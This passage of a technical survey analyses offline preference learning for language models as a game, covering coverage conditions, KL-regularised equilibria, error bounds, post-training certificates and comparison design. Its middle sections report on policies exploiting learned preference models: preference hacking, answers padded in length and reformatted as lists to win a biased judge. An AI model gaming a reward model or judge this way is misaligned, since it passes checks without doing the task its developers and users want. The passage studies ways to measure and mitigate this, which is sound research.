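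In the last column of the table, readers dislike an answer with both an example and a source because it is too long, which adds an interaction of −log 6 to d's reward. The two recorded pairs don't involve d, so their win rates don't change. The additive model fits them perfectly, passes any test on held-out comparisons, and still recommends d. But b now beats d 80% of the time, so the true gap is 1.2 out of a possible 2. More comparisons of the same two pairs would only make the estimates of θ₁ and θ₂ more precise.

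Adding the interaction would make the model class correct, but the class's coefficient for d would become infinite because the data contain no information about the interaction. A larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but the same data cover it less well.

The data may not reveal which class to use. Wang and colleagues prove this for games with recorded payoffs, using two games with three players, each choosing between actions 0 and 1. In the data, player 1 never takes action 1, and player 2 takes it a quarter of the time. In both games, player 1 receives 0.4, plus 0.1 for taking action 1. The second game adds another 0.2 when players 1 and 2 both take action 1. If player 1 switches to action 1, their average payoff is 0.50 in the first game and 0.55 in the second. Both games produce the same data, so any test for the interaction is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

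Their method for choosing between classes can therefore abstain, returning no model. It fits models that allow interactions among more and more players, and computes an equilibrium for each. It then scores every model on all of those equilibria and on every deviation from them by a single player. If the data can't support one of these scores, or leave it too imprecise, the method abstains. Otherwise, it returns the simplest model whose worst score is close to the best. In simulated games with three, five and eight players, it returned a certified answer much less often when coverage was weak.

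## What does regularising towards a reference policy change?

The conditions so far concern the preference game without regularisation. In practice, developers usually change the game by penalising each policy for moving away from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A preference model is accurate only near its training data, and a penalised policy keeps some variety in its answers instead of always giving the same one.

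The penalty also makes the plug-in procedure safe under unilateral coverage, without pessimism. But the guarantee applies to the regularised game, and converting it into one for the original game loses much of the gain.

### The game with a penalty

The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy,

KL(π) = the sum over responses a of π(a) × log(π(a) / πref(a)).

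It is zero for the reference policy itself, and log 10 (about 2.3) for a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives a tenth of the time. In the regularised game, the first player's payoff is

J(π, π′) = M(π, π′) − KL(π)/η + KL(π′)/η.

Regularising subtracts a penalty from each player's payoff for its own divergence from the reference policy and adds the other player's penalty, so the game is still zero-sum and skew-symmetric. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Neither player can use a response that the reference policy never gives, because the divergence would be infinite.

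Against a fixed opponent π′, the best reply gives each response a with probability proportional to

πref(a) × exp(η × M(a, π′)).

At most one policy can be an equilibrium, meaning a best reply to itself. Suppose p and q were two different equilibrium policies. Because the divergence is strictly convex, every policy has exactly one best reply, and the best reply to p is p itself. Replying with q is therefore strictly worse, so J(q, p) < J(p, p) = 0. In the same way, J(p, q) < 0. But J(q, p) = −J(p, q) by skew symmetry, so the two can't both be negative.

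In the three-response cycle, with the same reference policy as before, the regularised equilibrium depends on η as follows.

| | a | b | c | Gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.32 |
| **η = 1** | 68% | 21% | 11% | 0.21 |
| **η = 10** | 58% | 6% | 36% | 0.19 |
| **η = 100** | 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.02 |
| **No penalty** | 33% | 17% | 50% | 0 |

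At η = 1 the equilibrium is still close to the reference policy. As regularisation weakens, the probability of b falls to 6% before it recovers towards its value in the original equilibrium.

### Small errors now cause small changes

Suppose response a beats response b 51% of the time, but the preference model estimates 49%. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, this error moves the equilibrium from always answering a to always answering b. If the reference policy gives the two responses equally often, the regularised equilibrium at η = 1 answers a 50.5% of the time under the true win rate and 49.5% under the estimate. At η = 100, the penalty is weaker and gives little protection against the error, and the figures are 88% and 12%.

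Zhang and colleagues prove in *Beyond Pessimism* that the change in the equilibrium is at most proportional to η and to the size of the error in the estimated margins. To prove this for preferences, let p be the regularised equilibrium under the true margins M*, q the one under the estimated margins M̂, and d the total difference between their probabilities.

1. Both policies are their own best replies, so log(q(a)/p(a)) equals η × [M̂(a, q) − M*(a, p)] plus a constant.
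2. Average both sides over q and subtract the average over p. The constant cancels. The left side becomes the divergence of q from p plus that of p from q, which is at least d² by Pinsker's inequality.
3. On the right side, M̂(q, q) and M*(p, p) are zero, because a policy has no margin over itself. Swapping the players in M̂(p, q) then leaves η × [M̂(q, p) − M*(q, p)].
4. The margin of p over itself has no error either, so the difference in brackets is at most d × E, where E is the largest error in any single response's margin over p.

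Therefore d² ≤ η × d × E, so d ≤ ηE. In the example with η = 1, E is 0.0202 and the probabilities change by a total of 0.02, so the bound is almost exact.

The third step removes the need to cover the learned policy, because skew symmetry makes the estimate M̂(q, q) zero whatever M̂ is. Only errors against the true equilibrium policy p remain, and unilateral coverage controls exactly those. Zhang and colleagues prove the result for any zero-sum game with this penalty, where the same cancellation occurs because one player's gain is the other's loss.

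### A faster rate without pessimism

Their algorithm is the plug-in procedure with a penalty, so it outputs q. It doesn't build confidence intervals or search over the models that fit the data.

The regularised gap of q is twice the most that any opponent can gain against it, counting the penalties. To bound it, compare q with its strongest opponent. The policy q is the best reply to itself under M̂, and the strongest opponent is the best reply to q under M*. Both are reweighted versions of the reference policy, and they differ only because of errors in the margins over q. The opponent's gain is the divergence of q from that best reply, divided by η. Zhang and colleagues show that this kind of divergence is at most half the squared difference between the exponents, so

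regularised gap ≤ η × (largest error in any response's margin over q)².

This error is against q, which the data may not cover. But q is close to p. An error in a margin is at most 2, so replacing q with p changes the error by at most 2d, which is at most 2ηE. The error against q is therefore at most (1 + 2η)E, and

regularised gap ≤ η × (1 + 2η)² × E².

(This is a shortened form of their proof, with different constants.) Unilateral coverage limits E² to C_uni times the average squared error on the data, and least squares makes that average about log(F/δ)/n, where F is again the number of candidate models. The theorem in *Beyond Pessimism* states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

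regularised gap ≤ constant × (η + η³) × C_uni × log(F/δ) / n.

Ten times as many comparisons make this bound ten times smaller, whereas the pessimistic bound of Ye and colleagues for the same game shrinks only as 1/√n. This bound shrinks faster because it depends on the square of the estimation error. With a penalty, a player's payoff is a smooth function of its policy and is flat at the maximum, so a small deviation from the best policy loses very little. In the two-response example at η = 1, an error of 0.04 in the margin causes a regularised gap of 0.0004, and halving the error divides the gap by four. Without the penalty, the same error causes a gap of 0.04, and halving the error only halves the gap.

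The advantage of the short proof above over the pessimistic bound depends on η. With a million candidate models, a 5% chance of failure and a coefficient of 100, guaranteeing a regularised gap of 0.2 at η = 1 requires about 3.3 million comparisons under the short proof and about 22 million under the pessimistic bound. The short proof requires 18 million at η = 2 and 220 million at η = 5, while the pessimistic bound requires about 22 million for any η.

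The coefficient C_uni also changes meaning, because it now refers to the regularised equilibrium. That policy sometimes gives every response the reference policy can give, so no pair is fully exempt from coverage. Suppose one of 100 equally likely responses beats each of the others 70% of the time, and the others tie. Without a penalty, the data need to cover only the 99 pairs that include the best response. At η = 10, the regularised equilibrium still gives the other 99 responses 64% of the time in total, so the data must also cover the pairs among them.

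### The self-play version

Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play, the practical substitute for computing the equilibrium exactly. Both players start from the reference policy. In round t, counting from zero, each player computes its best reply to the other's current policy under M̂. It then averages the log-probabilities of its current policy and that best reply, with weight 2/(t + 2) on the reply. The first round therefore replaces the reference policy with the best reply, and each later round gives the new reply less weight. In a preference game the two players always have the same policy, so one model can play both parts.

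After T rounds, the latest policy has the same guarantee as the exact equilibrium plus an optimisation error of at most 24η/√(T + 1), so there is no need to store the earlier policies. At η = 1, guaranteeing an optimisation error of at most 0.1 takes about 57,600 rounds. For the bound on this error to shrink as fast as 1/n, the number of rounds has to grow as n². These rounds need no new labels, but each one requires updating the language model.

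*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to games with H rounds of play. But its theorem requires η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²), where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. No reference policy that ever randomises its answer satisfies this condition.

### Coverage against a policy that is already known

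Unilateral coverage still refers to an equilibrium that nobody knows before training. With a penalty, however, that equilibrium can't be far from the reference policy, which everybody knows. The equilibrium p satisfies

p(a)/πref(a) = exp(η × M(a, p)) / (average of exp(η × M(b, p)) over reference responses b).

Margins lie between −1 and 1, so the numerator is at most e^η and the denominator is at least e^(−η). The ratio is therefore at most e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5. The same bound holds for the learned equilibrium q and for every policy that self-play produces.

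Now define a coefficient with the reference policy in place of the equilibrium policy:

C_ref = the largest value of πref(a) / μ(a, b) over all responses a and b.

It is finite if the data compare every response the reference policy gives with every possible opposing response. Since p(a) is at most e^(2η) × πref(a),

C_uni ≤ e^(2η) × C_ref.

Chen and Zhang (2026) introduced this condition as reference-anchored unilateral coverage in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*. They argue that it avoids the circularity of the usual condition, and that developers can estimate the coefficient because they know the reference policy.

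The factor e^(2η) gives a useful bound only when η is small. Suppose the reference policy gives 100 responses equally often and supplies both responses in each comparison. Then C_ref is 100, and C_uni is at most 100e^(2η), or 739 at η = 1. Even without a penalty, C_uni can't exceed 10,000, because no policy can give a response more than 100 times as often as this reference policy does. The penalty therefore gives a tighter bound only if η is below about 2.3, where e^(2η) is less than 100.

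Chen and Zhang use the condition for α-potential games, which can have any number of players. In such a game, a single function of everyone's policies, the potential, tracks how much any player gains by changing its own policy, with an error of at most α. (This α has nothing to do with the smallest probability above.) Their first algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and computes an exact regularised equilibrium. With m players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at most about

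m × η × e^(η(m − 1)) × C_ref × log(F/δ) / n.

Their second algorithm uses self-play, which adds to its bound an optimisation error that shrinks as 1/√T and a fixed bias of mα. The bias makes the algorithm a poor fit for cyclic preferences. If each response has a score and every margin is the difference between two scores, the sum of the players' scores is an exact potential and α is zero. In the three-response cycle, α is at least 0.6, so the bias is at least 1.2, which is as large as the gap of the worst policy in that game.

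*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* drops the potential and proves a similar 1/n bound for the exact regularised equilibrium of any game of this kind. The proof doesn't need the stability argument. It bounds the gap by the squared error against the learned policy q, as above, and then uses the fact that q is itself close to the reference policy. For preferences this gives

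regularised gap ≤ η × e^(2η) × C_ref × (average squared error on the data),

with no η³ term. The paper attributes the fast rate to the players' independence. When each player samples separately, the first-order errors in the value of the learned policy and in the value of the best deviation cancel. Its self-play algorithm outputs a mixture in which the players' choices are correlated, so the errors no longer cancel and the bound falls back to 1/√n.

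A calculation along the same lines goes one step further. The strongest opponent in the regularised game pays the penalty too, so it also stays within a factor of e^(2η) of the reference policy. The largest error over all responses can then give way to an average over policies that lie between q and this opponent. If both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy, the result is

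regularised gap ≤ η × e^(4η) × (average squared error on the data),

with no coverage coefficient at all. At η = 1, an average squared error of 0.001 guarantees a regularised gap of at most 0.055, even if the number of possible answers is astronomically large. At η = 5, the factor in front is about 2.4 billion.

### Returning to the original game

A policy with a small regularised gap can still lose often. Suppose the reference policy gives response c once in 10,000 answers, c always beats every other response, and the others tie. At η = 1, the regularised equilibrium gives c about 2.7 times in 10,000. Its regularised gap is exactly zero, but an opponent that always answers c wins almost every comparison, so the gap in the original game is almost 2. The regularised game gives this opponent no advantage because its penalty for departing from the reference policy is log 10,000, or about 9.2,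 while its margin is only about 1. The equilibrium gives c more than half the time only when η exceeds about 9.2.

The penalty hides the three-response counterexample in the same way. The reference policy never gives c, so both worlds have the same regularised equilibrium, the reference policy itself, and the plug-in procedure finds it. But in the original game, c beats that policy 62.5% of the time.

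Whether the regularised gap is the right measure depends on why the penalty is there. It is right for developers who want a policy that stays near the reference policy for its own sake. Ye and colleagues say that η represents how far to trust the preference labels, and that if η is large enough for the penalty to be negligible, the guarantee also applies to ordinary win rates.

It is possible to work out how large η has to be. At the regularised equilibrium p, no opponent π′ can gain anything once the penalties count, so

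M(π′, p) ≤ [KL(π′) − KL(p)]/η ≤ KL(π′)/η.

If the reference policy gives K responses equally often, an opponent that always gives one of them has a divergence of log K from it. The gap in the original game is therefore at most 2 log(K)/η. With 100 responses, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires an η of about 92. The bound is reasonably tight. Suppose one response wins 52% of the time against each of the other 99, which tie with one another. At η = 92, the regularised equilibrium gives the best response only 29% of the time, and its gap is 0.057.

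For free text, the η needed to guarantee that an opponent's margin is at most 0.05 depends on the opponent. It is about 1,400 for an opponent that always gives one particular answer with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰. An opponent that samples from the reference policy and keeps only the best 5% of answers has a divergence from that policy of log 20, or about 3, so an η of 60 is enough, however many possible answers there are.

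Values of η this large are far outside the range where the new bounds are strong. Raising η from 1 to 92 multiplies η + η³ by about 390,000. The factor e^(2η) becomes about 10⁸⁰, so the reference-anchored condition no longer has an advantage, and only the cap of 100 on the probability ratio limits C_uni.

A developer who cares about the original game has to balance two errors. The learned policy's gap there is at most its regularised gap plus 2 log(K)/η. For large η, the theorem in *Beyond Pessimism* makes the total roughly

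constant × η³ × C_uni × log(F/δ)/n + 2 log(K)/η.

A larger η shrinks the second term and increases the first. If C_uni stays the same as η changes, the best η grows as n^(1/4) and the bound on the gap shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. The pessimistic algorithm's bound applies directly to the original game, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

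This calculation uses upper bounds, so it does not prove that the regularised method is worse. Zhang and colleagues state their theorems only for the regularised gap, and a sharper analysis could give a faster rate. The bound with C_ref already gives a faster rate when the data include comparisons of all pairs. With K equally likely responses, the probability ratio never exceeds K, so K can replace e^(2η) and the regularised gap is at most η × K × C_ref times the average squared error. This bound grows only in proportion to η. Balancing it against 2 log(K)/η gives an η that grows as √n and a gap that shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as pessimism. But the resulting bound depends on K × C_ref, which can be far larger than the coefficient in the pessimistic bound.

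## Do language-model preference datasets have enough coverage, and can it be checked?

Real preference datasets have extremely poor coverage when measured by density ratios. Ye and colleagues give two examples. In a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant, the policy's probability for a response during training was on average more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times the initial model's. In 2024, Ye and colleagues found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's open model Gemma, using 15,000 prompts and treating the larger model as the source of responses for training the smaller one.

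The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, and the KL divergence is the average of that ratio's logarithm. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so C(π) is at least e^KL. Ye and colleagues don't say in which direction they measured the divergence. If they measured it from the model in training to the model that supplied the data, using natural logarithms, the coefficient is at least 10¹⁹⁸.

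Even 72 billion would be far too much. With a million candidate preference models and a 5% chance of failure, the bound in Ye and colleagues' pessimistic theorem would fall below 1/2 only after about 150 trillion comparisons. No policy's loss can exceed 1/2, so the bound is uninformative with fewer comparisons.

In the same paper's experiments, the training set has 60,000 prompts with two sampled responses each, or one pair per prompt. Unilateral coverage therefore fails on practically every prompt, and any guarantee has to rely on the preference model generalizing from the pairs in the data to other pairs.

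### Why whole-response ratios can overstate the problem

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes per token multiply. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.28 times as likely, the whole response becomes about e²⁵ times as likely. For the same change per token, this ratio is larger for longer responses.

Much of the change may also be in wording that makes no difference to the preference model. Suppose the reference policy expresses some idea in 10% of its answers, spread evenly over a billion wordings, and the new policy expresses it in half of its answers, always with the same one of those wordings. The density ratio for that answer is 5 billion. But if every candidate preference model treats the wordings alike, only the frequency of the idea matters, and it has risen by a factor of 5.

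The theorem of Ye and colleagues uses a coefficient of this less strict kind. They conclude from their two figures that it "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". But a density ratio is only an upper limit on this coefficient, so the figures don't establish that conclusion. They would establish it if a network's errors on two wordings of the same answer were unrelated, which seems unlikely, although wording surely matters sometimes.

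Distance from the reference policy is also a poor guide to which policies exploit the learned model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training against an ordinary reward model with training against one fine-tuned to give pessimistic scores. Without a KL penalty, the policy exploits errors in the ordinary model, while training against the pessimistic model finds a high-quality policy at a large divergence from the reference, which a penalty would have excluded. Methods that keep the policy near its starting point can also fail, as Rashidinejad and Tian show with constructed examples.

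### Restricting the opponent instead of the policy

When coverage is poor, full pessimism can have the strange effect of producing a policy that often gives responses no annotator has judged. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. In the data, the first always beats the second, and nobody has compared either with the third. The policy with the best worst case gives the first and third responses half the time each, so half of its responses are unjudged. It wins 25% of the time in that worst case. With 99 unjudged responses instead of one, the same reasoning spreads the policy evenly over the first response and those 99, so 99% of its responses are unjudged.

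If the third response in fact always loses to the first, a policy that always gives the first response beats this compromise 75% of the time. (The paper's formula gives 100%, because it counts the first response as always beating itself.)

The compromise is still right if the aim is to limit the duality gap whatever the true preferences are. Its gap can't exceed 1, while always giving the first response has a gap of 2 if the third beats it. So Gupta and colleagues change the aim by keeping the pessimism but letting the opponent choose only from a set of covered policies. For any two policies in the set, and any two preference models that still fit the data, the models' average squared disagreement when the policies play each other is at most C times their average squared disagreement on the data. Every policy whose density ratio never exceeds √C qualifies.

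In the example, the opponent can no longer choose the third response, and the solution is to always give the first. The learned policy could still choose the third response, but it doesn't, because in the worst case an unseen response loses every comparison with a covered one.

Let ε be the largest average disagreement on the data, in win probability, between two models that fit. Leaving out any KL penalty, the learned policy's true win rate against every covered policy is at least

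1/2 − 2√(Cε).

The square root arises because a disagreement is never more than 1, so its square is never more than the disagreement. The average squared disagreement is therefore at most ε on the data and at most Cε for covered policies, so their average disagreement is at most √(Cε). With C = 4, an ε of 0.0001 guarantees a win rate of at least 46%, but an ε of 0.01 guarantees only 10%. The result doesn't limit the duality gap, because an uncovered response might still win every time.

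Their practical algorithm, P3O, makes three approximations:

1. A KL penalty that keeps the opponent near the policy that supplied the data replaces the restriction on the opponent.
2. A running average of the learned policy's past versions, blended with the data policy, replaces the strongest opponent.
3. The preference model keeps training during the run. It shifts towards predictions that are unfavourable to the current policy, and pays a penalty for moving away from its original predictions on the data.

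The second step maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, so the guarantee doesn't apply to P3O. A variant, PRPO, uses a Bradley-Terry reward model instead of the general preference model.

Gupta and colleagues first tested the exact objective by brute force on games with three responses, where the third made up between 0% and 20% of the samples. They scored each policy by its lowest win rate against covered responses. This score resembles a duality gap, except that it leaves out the third response when the data contain no samples of it. In a game whose equilibrium gives the third response only 10% of the time, the restricted version did consistently well, especially when that response was very rare in the data. When the third response was good, even a little data could be enough for the plug-in equilibrium to do well without pessimism.

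The language-model experiments used a 770-million-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to give helpful answers, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge. They compared P3O and PRPO with DPO, REINFORCE (a standard way to maximise reward) and Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues that plays against an average of its own past policies. On summaries, P3O and PRPO had higher win rates against the reference policy than all three, and DPO got worse with prolonged training. On helpfulness, Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O.

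The answers differed more. On helpfulness, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers 40–50% longer than P3O and PRPO did. REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its answers as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half. When the judge looked for concision as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. On summaries, REINFORCE inflated the length but stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did, which is further evidence that KL divergence doesn't measure this kind of failure.

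These are win rates against a handful of opponents, and they depend on a judge that, like the training model, favours long answers. They don't measure the duality gap. They also don't test the restriction on the opponent, because Gupta and colleagues set the extra penalty towards the data policy to zero, reasoning that the data policy and the reference policy were similar. The experiments are better evidence for the third step, the adversarial preference model.

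### Changing the dataset while keeping the method

An experiment has to vary the data to isolate the effect of coverage. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues did this with simulated games instead of language models. They trained expert players to convergence and saved earlier versions of them as rookies. They then recorded games by four kinds of team (all experts, experts with one rookie, all rookies, and players who move at random) and simulated preferences between the recorded games. Every dataset is the same size, and the first four columns of the table show its mix of games.

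| All experts | One rookie | All rookies | Random | Return in Overcooked | Return in Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 238.9 | −18.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | −29.0 |

In Overcooked, two players cook in a shared kitchen. In Reference, each player has to reach a landmark that only the other player can identify. Training on expert games alone produced the worst results in both, partly because expert play contains little contrast between good and bad for a reward model to learn from. In Reference, the reward model's predictions became uninformative.

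Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the experiments confirm the need for unilateral coverage. The relevant comparison is between the second and third rows, because only the second dataset contains games in which one player departs from expert play. The difference in returns is large in Overcooked, though returns in the third row vary widely between runs (a standard deviation of 55). The two rows do not differ in Reference, and in a third game, Spread, all four datasets gave returns of about −21. In a fourth, Tag, the share of expert play mattered more than diversity.

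The experiments measured the team's return, not the gain from deviating, so they don't directly measure the distance from equilibrium. In Overcooked, Reference and Spread, the players also share a goal. Tag has two opposing sides, but Zhang and colleagues trained only the predators, against a fixed prey, so no opponent adapted to exploit the learned policy.

Good coverage wasn't enough by itself. The learning method subtracts a penalty for moves that are rare in the data. Without that penalty, even the most diverse dataset gave a return of exactly 0 in Overcooked. In Tag, the same dataset gave 4.1 without the penalty and 29.5 with the strongest one.

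### The circularity of unilateral coverage

Zhang and colleagues could add games with one deviating player because they had already trained the experts. Someone collecting preference data has no expert policy to deviate from. Chen and Zhang call this circularity the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". They consider the unilateral coverage assumption unverifiable, and also ill-posed because a game may have several equilibria.

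The objection is serious for planning and for auditing a dataset in advance. It doesn't undermine the theorems, because the pessimistic algorithms never use the coverage coefficient as an input. Having several equilibria also isn't much of a problem in a preference game, because the definition of the coefficient can use the equilibrium that the data cover best.

Checking a trained policy doesn't require knowing the true equilibrium. The policy's duality gap depends only on how it performs against each opponent, so the relevant comparisons are between its own responses and all others. The check is to find how badly the policy could lose under any preference model that the data have not ruled out.

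### A certificate computed after training

Let V be the set of preference models that still fit the data, chosen so that it contains the true model with 95% confidence. For any policy π, define

cert(π) = 2 × (the largest M(b, π) over all responses b and all models M in V).

If V contains the true model, the true gap of π is at most cert(π). This bound holds for every policy at once, so it is valid even if the same data were used to choose π. Without KL penalties, the pessimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues returns the policy with the smallest certificate, because a policy's lowest plausible win rate determines its largest possible loss.

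If even the smallest certificate is large, the data don't cover any equilibrium policy well against every opponent. An equilibrium policy with that coverage would have a small certificate, and the returned policy's certificate would be no larger.

In world 1 of the three-response example, a and b tie, a beats c 75% of the time, and c always beats b. Suppose we start with 3,800 comparisons of a with b and none involving c. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,800 comparisons of a pair give its margin to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for all three pairs together. Assume that the observed win rates equal the true ones, and that V allows every combination of margins within these limits. The table below gives the resulting certificates, and each of its last two columns includes 3,800 further comparisons.

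| Policy | True gap | a with b only | a with c added | b with c added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always a** | 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| **a two-thirds, b one-third** | 0 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 2.00 |
| **a half, c half** | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| **Always b** | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Before anyone compares c with anything, it might always beat a, so always answering a has the worst possible certificate although its true gap is zero. The smallest certificate available to any policy is about 1.01. (The earlier lower bound of 1/3 was for a learner who knew that only two worlds were possible, whereas V allows many more.)

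Once the data include comparisons of a with c, c's margin over a is at most −0.45. The largest remaining risk in always answering a is that b might beat it by a margin of 0.05, so the certificate falls to 0.10 and no opponent wins more than 52.5% of the time. The data still don't compare b with c, but that comparison doesn't affect a policy that always answers a. Adding comparisons of b with c instead would help very little, because c might still beat a every time.

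### What the certificate assumes

The certificate is reliable only if the class of models contains the true one. In the earlier case of an answer with both an added example and a source, a model that assumes the two effects add up would eventually give the combined answer a certificate of zero, although its true gap is 1.2. The labels must also reflect the preferences that matter in use, and the prompts must come from the same distribution as those in use. If the calculation includes only a list of responses, the certificate does not cover opponents outside the list.

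Wang and colleagues give a certificate that doesn't require the model class to be correct. They fit the payoffs on one part of the data and use the rest to measure the error. Their certificate is the sum of

- the gap of the chosen policy in the learned game,
- an upper limit on the payoff error when everyone follows that policy, and
- an upper limit on the payoff error under the worst-predicted deviation by one player.

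The certificate applies to games with finitely many actions and known sampling probabilities, and to a looser notion of equilibrium in which players may coordinate. In simulations with 2,048 games per family, the median certificate was 42.5% smaller with bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors than with bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality.

This certificate would be very loose if applied directly to preferences, because it measures squared error against recorded outcomes, which includes their randomness. If a response wins 70% of the time, even a perfect model has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 against single labels. The square root of that is 0.46, so the certificate would allow for an error of 46 percentage points even though the model has none. An analyst could separate the noise from the model's error if the dataset had several labels for the same pair.

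### Why free text is harder

The calculation is easy for a short list of responses with separate confidence intervals. For each opposing response, it averages the upper ends of the margins over the policy, then takes the largest average. But with one compared pair per prompt, nearly every interval would run from −1 to 1. A useful certificate for a language model therefore has to rely on generalisation, so V becomes a set of neural networks, and the maximisation runs over all of them and every possible response.

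Ye and colleagues note that for general neural networks, the uncertainty about a pair of policies has no closed form and searching all policies for the most uncertain opponent is difficult. An approximate search can't replace a full search because it only gives a lower bound on the certificate. If it finds an opponent and a plausible model that give a margin of 0.3, the certificate must be at least 0.6. If it finds nothing, a stronger opponent may still exist. P3O's adversarial preference model has the same limitation, because gradient descent finds an unfavourable model but doesn't guarantee that it is the worst one.

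Restricting the opponent makes the search over opponents manageable, which is half of the problem. If an opponent may not give any answer more than 20 times as often as the reference policy does, it can do no better than to give only the best 5% of the reference policy's answers. An analyst could therefore sample 1,000 reference answers for a prompt, find the highest plausible margin of each over the returned policy, and average the top 50. Apart from sampling error, this average is an upper limit on the margin of every such opponent, however many possible answers there are. But finding the highest plausible margin still requires a search over networks. Training ten preference models and taking the largest of their predictions gives only a lower limit on it, since all ten may share the same mistake.

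## How can comparisons be chosen so that the data cover what is needed?

Developers who can still collect labels can choose which responses to compare. A good choice can cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 50, but which choice is good depends on the equilibrium, which nobody knows at the start. Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting labels in rounds and using the early ones to choose later comparisons.

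### Three designs for 100 responses

Suppose one of 100 responses to a prompt beats all the others. The equilibrium policy always gives this winner, so unilateral coverage requires comparisons of the winner with each of the other responses. The coefficient is one divided by the probability of the rarest such comparison, counting the two orders separately. In an earlier example, about 6,600 comparisons of the winner with each loser were enough to guarantee that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time. The last column gives the total number of comparisons at which each design can expect to have compared the winner with every loser at least that many times.

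| Design | Unilateral coefficient | Winner meets a given loser | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner against every response evenly** | 100 | 1 in 100 | 660,000 |
| **Both drawn from a policy with half its weight on the winner** | 396 | 1 in 198 | 1.3 million |
| **Both drawn uniformly** | 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 33 million |

If both responses come independently from the same policy, the best weight to put on the winner is one half. With weight p on the winner and the rest spread evenly over the other responses, the coefficient is 99/(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 1/2.

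Both designs that favour the winner require guessing which response that is. If a developer puts half the weight on a loser by mistake, the coefficient rises to 39,204, which is worse than sampling uniformly. If that loser is on one side of every comparison, the coefficient is infinite, because the winner is compared with only one other response. But the labels still show which responses beat the wrong guess. The winner must be one of them, so the next round can concentrate on those responses.

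If the result of every comparison were certain, a knockout tournament would find the winner after 99 comparisons. The winner would have been compared with at most seven of the others by then, and comparing it with the rest would confirm that it beats them all. This takes about 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

### How many labels a short list needs

Real labels are noisy, so each pair needs many of them. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, study how to find the winner when the learner chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier results. Their algorithm for general matrix games repeatedly finds an opponent against which the typical candidate does badly, compares all remaining candidates with it, and drops the worse half. If the winner beats response i with probability 1/2 + Δᵢ, the number of comparisons is about

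log(1/δ) × (the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all losers i),

up to constants and further logarithms, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. If the winner beats each of the 99 others 70% of the time, this comes to about 7,400 for 95% confidence. Someone who knew the winner in advance would still need about 1/Δᵢ² comparisons to confirm each result, so the initial ignorance costs only constants and logarithms.

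The formula gives a very large number if the winner barely beats the others. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that comparisons among the losers can then help. Suppose the winner beats each loser only 51% of the time, but each loser also loses to 49 of the other losers 90% of the time. The formula gives 990,000 before the confidence factor. The paper's upper bound is roughly 1,300, again ignoring constants and logarithms, because it takes few labels to find a response that clearly beats a given loser. The paper also proves matching lower bounds. When the winner is every loser's strongest opponent, as in the 70% example if the others all tie, comparisons among losers don't reduce the number of labels in this way.

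This shortcut relies on knowing that some response beats all the others. The learner can then eliminate 99 responses and accept the one left, even with little direct evidence about how it compares with them. If a cycle is possible, the last response might also lose to another response, and only comparing it directly with the others can rule that out.

When no response beats all the others, the number of comparisons needed depends on how many responses the equilibrium uses. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria*, consider n-by-n games in which a query returns an exact payoff. Finding an equilibrium takes on the order of n² queries in the worst case, which occurs when the equilibrium uses every row and column. If the equilibria use at most k rows and k columns, their algorithm finds all of them with about nk⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic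 factors. For a million responses and k = 3, that is 243 million queries for a table of a trillion entries. For 100 responses and the same k, the formula gives 24,300 queries, more than the 10,000 entries in the table.

Small values of k may be common. Dudík and colleagues computed equilibria for more than a million preference matrices sampled from a dataset of search rankings. The vast majority of these equilibria included one or three options, and none included more than five. The options were ranking methods, so this is only weak evidence about answers to prompts.

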